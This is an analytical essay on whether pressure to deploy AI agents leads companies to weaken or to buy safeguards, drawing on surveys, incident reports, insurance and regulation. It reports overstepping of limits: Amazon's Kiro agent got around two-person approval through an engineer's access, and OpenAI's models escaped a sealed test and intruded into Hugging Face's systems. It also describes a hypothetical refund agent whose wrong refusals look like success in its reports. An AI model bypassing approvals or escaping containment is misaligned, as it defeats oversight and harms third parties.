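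Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. According to Gizmodo, it was working with an engineer who had unusually broad permissions, and the system treated Kiro as an extension of that engineer, so it could proceed without approval. The company still had the approval rule, but the agent bypassed it by using the engineer's access, much as OpenClaw uses an employee's access on their laptop.

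Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had also set a target for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week and closely tracked their progress. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejects this account and attributes the December outage to user error. Both explanations may be right, since an engineer can make a mistake that better access rules would have blocked. The target doesn't prove that pressure caused the outage, because it rewarded engineers for using Kiro, not for skipping approval. Once most engineers use a tool every week, it will also be involved in many outages that would have happened anyway.

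A similar dispute followed later failures at Amazon's online shop. In March, a briefing note for an engineers' meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Fortune (2026) reported on 12 March that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been removed from the note before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers.

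If Amazon's version is correct, the failure was a larger case of the retailer's problem with four versions of the returns policy. If the note's first draft is correct, engineers were using AI in ways Amazon had not yet learned to control, which would support the argument. Outsiders can't tell which version is right.

### What incident counts can't show

Adding up incidents across companies doesn't show the effect of pressure either. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security software vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents were running. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. Acting out of scope could mean deleting a database or just opening a file the agent wasn't meant to open. A company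 with a thousand agents is also more likely to have seen it happen than a company with two, even if it supervises each agent better.

### Evidence that companies hold back

Many companies respond to risk by slowing down. The study by Pan and colleagues found that most deployed agents run for only a few steps before a person steps in, and about half serve the company's own staff. In Dataiku's survey of chief executives, 34% would not let AI make decisions without human approval, and 51% had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation. The share who felt confident about deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year. Even so, 83% planned to have agents in full production in 2026.

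People closer to the technology report even more delays. In a survey of more than 800 senior data executives, Dataiku (2025) found that 52% had delayed or blocked agents because they could not explain the agents' decisions. In early 2026, 85% of chief information officers said an inability to explain agents' decisions had delayed or stopped projects before production. 24x7 reports that in a survey by Apono, which sells access controls, 98% of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, narrowed them or added review steps.

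The same company can be counted in both Apono's 98%, which describes security delaying AI, and Delinea's 90%, which describes AI weakening security. A security team may delay one agent for three months and give another too much access. Each survey counts a company after a single occurrence, so a large company with many projects can easily appear in both figures. The sellers benefit from both findings because they can market access controls as a way to release agents either faster or more safely.

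Missing safeguards, rather than existing ones, cause some of the delay. In a Ponemon survey described by ASIS International, 43% of respondents said their organisation lacked proper controls for managing agents, and only 38% had adopted agents fully or partially. Organisations without controls may be holding back for that reason, which would be the opposite of what would happen if pressure to deploy led firms to remove safeguards.

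The most direct measure of whether companies are removing human approval comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site. In August, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated test results alone, or were preparing to within a year. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) puts the July figure at 75%. Companies rarely change their plans that much in a month, so part of the fall probably reflects different respondents. The August figure is still a majority, but these companies are replacing a human check with an automated one, which may be better or worse than the person it replaces. Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

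This evidence is only slightly reassuring, for two reasons. First, much of it is old by the standards of the field. Agents can now work alone for much longer than those Pan and colleagues studied, so managers have more to gain from leaving them unsupervised. Second, careful teams are more likely to answer questions about how they supervise their agents, since companies that have removed their checks have little reason to volunteer.

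Neither point proves that companies have become reckless. Some of the extra freedom given to newer agents is probably justified. The surveys of security staff may also overstate the problem, because those staff hear about every argument over access but seldom about the projects that went smoothly.

### How to find out whether pressure is the cause

A proper test would compare similar agents released under different amounts of pressure. For each agent, researchers would record whether the team had a fixed deadline or a usage target, which checks it removed and when, what error rate it had measured beforehand, and how many serious incidents followed per thousand actions. None of the surveys and incident counts described here makes this comparison, and no published study seems to have done so.

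A simple comparison of companies would not isolate the effect of pressure to deploy. Ambitious companies probably face more pressure and also give their AI agents harder work, so they would have more accidents even if pressure made no difference. Accidents also lead companies to add safeguards, as Replit did. A survey taken afterwards could find the strictest safeguards at the companies with the worst records, which could be misread as evidence that safeguards cause accidents.

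A large company could get better evidence by introducing usage targets in stages. It could set a target like Amazon's for a randomly chosen half of its teams, wait six months before setting it for the rest, and compare accidents in the two groups during that time. The groups would otherwise be alike, so a clear difference would be due to the target.

Serious incidents are hard to study because they are rare. If 1% of agents cause one each year under normal conditions and 2% do so under pressure, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many comparable agents, so an insurer or a regulator would probably have to combine records from many firms.

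The decision to remove a check would be much easier to study. Suppose 20% of teams under normal conditions remove human approval without first measuring the agent's error rate, and 40% of teams under pressure do so. About 80 teams in each group would be enough to detect that difference. The study would not show how much damage followed, but it would test the disputed claim that pressure leads teams to give agents more freedom than test results justify. Companies already have most of the necessary records, because their software logs changes to an agent's permissions and their test results are dated.

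## Whether pressure to deploy leads firms to pay for safety

Pressure to deploy can tempt some managers to turn off safeguards, but it can also lead others to pay for better ones. A pilot earns nothing if it fails its security review or never reaches its reliability threshold, so a company in a hurry has a reason to fix these problems. Spending on safeguards is indeed growing quickly. But companies have much more reason to prevent everyday mistakes that cost them money than to prevent rare disasters or harm to outsiders.

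### Why a stalled pilot could pay for safeguards

The argument is that unreliable behaviour and weak risk controls keep useful systems out of production. A company that fixes these problems gets the savings it has been waiting for, and a supplier that fixes them wins customers. Both should therefore spend more on testing, monitoring, access limits and better-behaved models.

The retailer would find such spending worthwhile. Its refund agent, once connected to the company's systems, saves $3.80 per request, or $380,000 a year, before counting mistakes. Suppose the security team won't release the agent until engineers add payment limits and test it against hidden instructions, and that this work costs $100,000. Each month of delay loses nearly $32,000 in savings, so the work would pay for itself in a little over three months. A finance director who wants returns this year should be keen to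 approve it.

This works only because the security team can block the release. If the head of customer service could release the agent without the extra work, skipping it would be quicker and save $100,000. The same deadline therefore works against safety at a company whose reviewers can only give advice.

### Whether safeguards get pilots into production

Gartner names inadequate risk controls among the causes of abandoned projects, but doesn't estimate how many projects each cause ended. It also claims that companies that master certain fundamentals are twice as successful as others at getting pilots into production. This would be the most direct evidence for the argument, but Gartner doesn't publish its sample or define mastery. It also doesn't publish the conversion rates, so "twice as successful" could mean 80% against 40%, or 10% against 5%.

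The fundamentals also seem to cover all five weaknesses that Gartner then discusses: unclear business value, unready data, rising costs, late attention to responsible AI, and poorly prepared staff. Only responsible AI is mainly about safety, so even a well-measured doubling would not show that safeguards caused it.

A better-documented survey by Gartner (2025) covered 360 respondents at organisations with at least 250 employees. Organisations that regularly audited and assessed their AI systems were over three times more likely to report high value from generative AI. Those that bought governance products from vendors were 1.9 times more likely to report higher value. Kjell Carlsson, a Gartner analyst, points out that some governance practices only reduce risk and help with legal compliance, while others also make a project more valuable. A company that buys safeguards purely for the return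 would skip the ones that only reduce risk to other people.

Some of these comparisons may reverse cause and effect. Organisations that had extended generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value. Gartner counts this as a governance practice, but a company usually extends a system because it already works.

McKinsey's results raise a similar problem. Its high performers were more likely than other respondents to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that high performers were working to reduce more kinds of risk, including unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. But in most business functions, high performers were over three times as likely as other respondents to be scaling agents, so they may have been addressing unauthorised actions because they had more agents that could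 take them.

The safeguards may therefore have followed deployment rather than made it possible. That would still be encouraging, because it would mean that companies add controls as they come to rely on AI. But it would not show that controls get pilots into production, and companies' efforts to reduce a risk may not succeed. A company with many stalled pilots could test whether better controls help by paying for them in a random half of the pilots and counting how many in each half reached production within a year.

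Deloitte warns that companies that treat governance as a "checkbox exercise" may be unable to move AI out of the pilot phase. Its survey doesn't test this, but it shows which safeguards companies are likely to want. Among the AI risks that concerned them most, 73% of respondents chose data privacy or security, and 46% chose the quality, consistency and explainability of models.

### What companies spend

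Gartner (2026) forecast in August that spending on products for securing AI would reach $2.8 billion in 2026, up 83% from 2025, and $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast includes $508 million for protecting AI applications, $433 million for controlling how staff use AI, and $275 million for governance platforms, which track a company's AI systems and enforce its policies.

Spending on securing AI equals about 4.4% of what customers pay for AI models and platforms, up from about 4.0% last year. Gartner puts customers' spending on models and platforms at $64 billion, according to ICTbusiness. This is a fairer comparison than with the $2.59 trillion that Gartner (2026) expects the world to spend on AI this year. Security spending is tiny beside that total, but much of the total goes to data centres and chips, which most companies don't buy themselves. Security spending is growing faster than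 spending on models and platforms together (up 63%), but more slowly than spending on generative AI models alone (up 117%).

The forecasts are a rough guide to how much safety companies buy. They leave out most of the work that companies do themselves, such as the $200,000 a year the retailer would spend on clerks' time to check every decision. They also include protection against attackers, which a company would need even if its model never made a mistake. The forecasts are uncertain too. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) predicted in February that spending on AI governance would reach $492 million this year, far above the August figure for governance platforms, though Gartner may have defined the market differently.

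In its February forecast, Gartner attributes the growth to regulation, which it expects to cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030. Some of this growth would have happened even if every pilot had succeeded, because some companies buy governance platforms to satisfy regulators.

ICTbusiness quotes a Gartner analyst who sees customers moving towards providers that can demonstrate reliability as well as low cost and speed. Providers that build evaluation into their products gain an edge. In the Princeton tests, recent models broke rules less often than older ones. This is what a market that rewards reliability should produce, but developers also have other reasons to improve their models.

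The same analyst says AI budgets are coming under closer scrutiny, which could lead companies to test less. Tests use the same paid model as live work, so running each test request once instead of five times cuts testing fees by 80%. McKinsey's survey doesn't show whether the companies that limited their use of AI because of cost also cut testing.

### How competition affects buyers and suppliers

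*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out who would pay for safety. One supplier provides a language model to several competing firms. The supplier chooses how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm decides how much to spend on further training, then how much to sell. If there is an accident, only the firms face penalties or damage to their reputations.

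In simplified form, a firm's cost per unit sold is:

c = a + b/n^β

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the extra cost from accidents, and *β* measures how quickly that extra cost falls as data increases. If β is 0.5, halving the extra cost takes four times as much data. Each improvement is more expensive than the last, so even a careful firm eventually stops paying for more data.

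Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. For example, if a retailer spends $100,000 on safety training that cuts its own costs by $60,000 and takes customers worth $70,000 in profit from its rivals, it gains $30,000. The industry as a whole loses $40,000, because the rivals' loss cancels the $70,000. Competition can therefore encourage safety, although people often blame it for discouraging safety.

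The supplier may invest too little in safety because the firms that buy from it keep part of the benefit. Suppose $10 million of safety training would save 1,000 firms $20,000 each, or $20 million in total. If the supplier can recover only 40% of that through higher fees, it collects $8 million, so it doesn't do the training. Making the supplier liable for accidents leads to a similar result in Tsoy's model, since the supplier can pass some of the cost on in its fees.

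The model supports the argument as it applies to ordinary accidents that cost firms money. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. Firms can also invest more in safety than is best for their industry's profits and still invest too little to protect the public.

### Rules that companies write but don't follow

A company can also pay for measures that make it look safe without making it safer. Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 34% of organisations had well-defined AI governance structures and policies but only partly followed them, and another 22% relied on basic or improvised policies. A policy that requires a clerk to review large refunds protects nobody if the clerk approves them unread, but it may still get a project through its governance review.

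Outside audits can have the same weakness. Illinois and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to obtain third-party audits. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* objects that neither state licenses the auditors, sets standards for their independence or attaches legal consequences to the results. A developer could meet the requirement by choosing a lenient auditor.

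Connecticut will try another approach from July 2027, when it can license up to five organisations to verify AI systems. Verification will be voluntary, but it will count as evidence in a company's favour if the company is sued. CSIS, a Washington research institute, supports this approach. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the approach, sponsored CSIS's research.

### Which failures a company has reason to prevent

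Even a company that takes its own rules seriously will pay mainly to prevent the losses it bears itself. Suppose a retailer's agent makes 2,000 wrong decisions a year, each costing the retailer $500. The agent also has a one-in-fifty chance each year of leaking customers' personal data, which would cause $50 million of harm. The retailer would bear a tenth of that harm through fines and lost business, and the customers would bear the rest.

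| Failure | Expected number a year | Harm each time | Retailer's share | Expected yearly harm to everyone | Expected yearly loss to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 2,000 | $500 | All | $1 million | $1 million |
| Leak of personal data | 0.02 | $50 million | One-tenth | $1 million | $100,000 |

The two failures do equal harm on average. Suppose a safeguard against either one costs $200,000 a year and halves the number of failures. The retailer buys the safeguard against wrong decisions because it saves the company $500,000 a year. It doesn't buy the safeguard against leaks, which would save it only $50,000 a year, even though that safeguard would prevent as much harm as the first, an average of $500,000 a year.

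The retailer is also unlikely to learn from experience, because without the second safeguard it has an 82% chance of going ten years without a leak. In that time, the manager who refused to pay for the safeguard would seem to have saved $2 million.

Trout (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, based on research on many industries. Market forces already give companies a reason to prevent small accidents and harm to their own customers, who can shop elsewhere, but much less reason to prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders. Trout adds that people tend to be overconfident about rare disasters, so a company may underestimate even its own share of the loss.

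In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CSIS notes that Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for $100 million in computing resources for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its analysis. The intrusion caused no substantial harm, but it shows that an outsider can be left to deal with the consequences of another company's test.

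Firms are even less likely to pay to fix misbehaviour that looks like success. Suppose the refund agent refuses 1,000 valid claims of $50 each, and only 200 of the customers complain and get their money. The retailer keeps $40,000 that it owes, and its reports show lower costs and quick decisions. Some of those customers may shop elsewhere, but the retailer won't know why. It would find the wrong refusals if it compared the agent's decisions with those of experienced clerks, but would miss most of them if it looked only for expensive complaints.

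One safeguard can prevent several kinds of failure. If engineers restrict the agent to one customer's records at a time, it can't use another customer's order in an ordinary refund, and it can't leak as much data. A company that pays for the restriction to prevent routine mistakes also gets protection against a rare, large leak at no extra cost. This overlap is less likely with safeguards that never help with ordinary work, such as a plan for warning a million customers about a leak.

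### Making the company pay for the harm

Liability can bring the company's interests closer to everyone else's. If the law made the retailer pay the whole $50 million, halving the risk would save it $500,000 a year on average, and the $200,000 safeguard would be worth buying.

Full liability works only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't. A retailer with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so halving the risk saves it only $100,000 a year, and it still won't buy the safeguard. In this example, a company needs at least $20 million in assets before full liability makes the safeguard worthwhile.

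Contracts often leave the company that uses a model with most of the risk. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other leading suppliers have comparable terms. The retailer pays $50,000 a year for its agent, so under such a contract it could recover at most a thousandth of a $50 million loss. Suppliers still have reputations to protect, and the main ones cover customers against intellectual property claims. But the threat of damages gives them little reason to prevent most other failures.

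The *Moffatt* decision shows that a company can already be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. Clearer rules for AI in general have been slow to arrive. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The European Union extended its rules on defective products to software in 2024, but CSIS expects little effect before the end of the decade.

### What insurers reward and what they exclude

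An insurer can replace a rare loss with a yearly premium. If it covered the whole $50 million, it would need to charge at least $1 million a year without the safeguard and $500,000 with it. The $500,000 discount would easily justify the safeguard's $200,000 cost.

Insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to be careful if the premium stays the same whatever the company does, a problem known as *moral hazard*. Trout explains that insurers can counter it by pricing each customer individually, monitoring customers, requiring certain precautions, or leaving the customer to pay part of each loss. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

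The companies that most need this discipline may not buy insurance. The retailer with $10 million in assets has an expected loss of only $200,000 a year if it stays uninsured, so it would not willingly pay $500,000 for a policy. Trout therefore proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to insure against catastrophic risks. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though AIUC did not fund the research.

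So far, many insurers have prepared to exclude AI risks rather than price them. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, has issued three exclusions for generative AI that let insurers refuse claims for injury, property damage and other harms. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. But Insurance Journal (2026) found in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers were using the exclusions, and a lawyer it interviewed expected some to charge for the risk instead.

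An insurance exclusion for AI could make a wealthy company more careful, because the company must bear its own losses, but it offers no reward for good controls. The broadest wording, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, rules out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company loses its cover however good its safeguards are.

A small group of specialist insurers does reward safeguards. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover, and each policy includes an independent certification of the system. AIUC offers up to $50 million to companies that pass its own standard, AIUC-1. LRQA, which helps companies prepare for the standard, describes an audit of policies and technical safeguards that includes thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC argues that certification pushes suppliers towards better practices and gives companies a reason to adopt AI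 sooner. This repeats the argument about stalled pilots, and AIUC has a financial interest in it being true.

Munich Re has a policy that comes close to insuring a reliability threshold. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reports cover of up to 15 million euros or dollars for suppliers whose systems fail in defined ways. Such a policy gives the insurer a direct interest in good tests, but it covers only the failures the two sides thought to define.

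Insurers can't easily extend this approach to large losses because many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year and almost never more than 40. If the failures all come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer will have no claims in most years and 1,000 claims about one year in 50. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

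Insurers also lack good data on losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had suffered losses linked to AI. An insurer can't use this figure to set a premium because it doesn't show what share of insured companies had losses. The article also predicts disputes in which a customer blames the developer and the developer blames the customer for setting up the agent badly.

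Cyber insurance grew into a large market without making companies much safer, according to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS describes. Insurers competed on price, and their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. CSIS thinks AI insurers could do better if they had shared records of incidents and independent checks. Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a market for AI insurance to develop and think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated, but that market could also grow without reducing harm.

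### European rules and the cost of delay

Regulation can require a safeguard that neither the company nor its insurer would choose to pay for. For uses it classifies as high-risk, the European Union's AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among these uses. A tool that screens job applicants would probably have to meet these requirements, but the retailer's refund agent probably would not.

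An amendment that took effect in July gave companies more time to prepare for the EU AI Act by moving the start of its main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until those dates, the duties put less pressure on companies to spend on safeguards, though a firm that sells a long-lived product may still prefer to design for the duties now.

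The main objection to stricter rules is that they also slow useful systems. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and can slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. A six-month review would cost the retailer $190,000 in lost savings. If the agent made fewer mistakes than the clerks, the delay would hurt customers too. CSIS argues that missing insurance also slows adoption, because many businesses won't take on a risk they can't insure.

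The strength of this objection depends on the size of the risk. If a company has a one-in-fifty chance each year of a $50 million leak, a required safeguard costing $200,000 prevents an average of $500,000 of harm. If another company's chance is one in a thousand, the same safeguard prevents only $25,000. A rule covering both would protect the public from the first company but make the second spend far more than the safeguard is worth. The European law is meant to avoid this by singling out high-risk uses, but regulators had to draw up the list without good figures on how often such systems cause serious harm.
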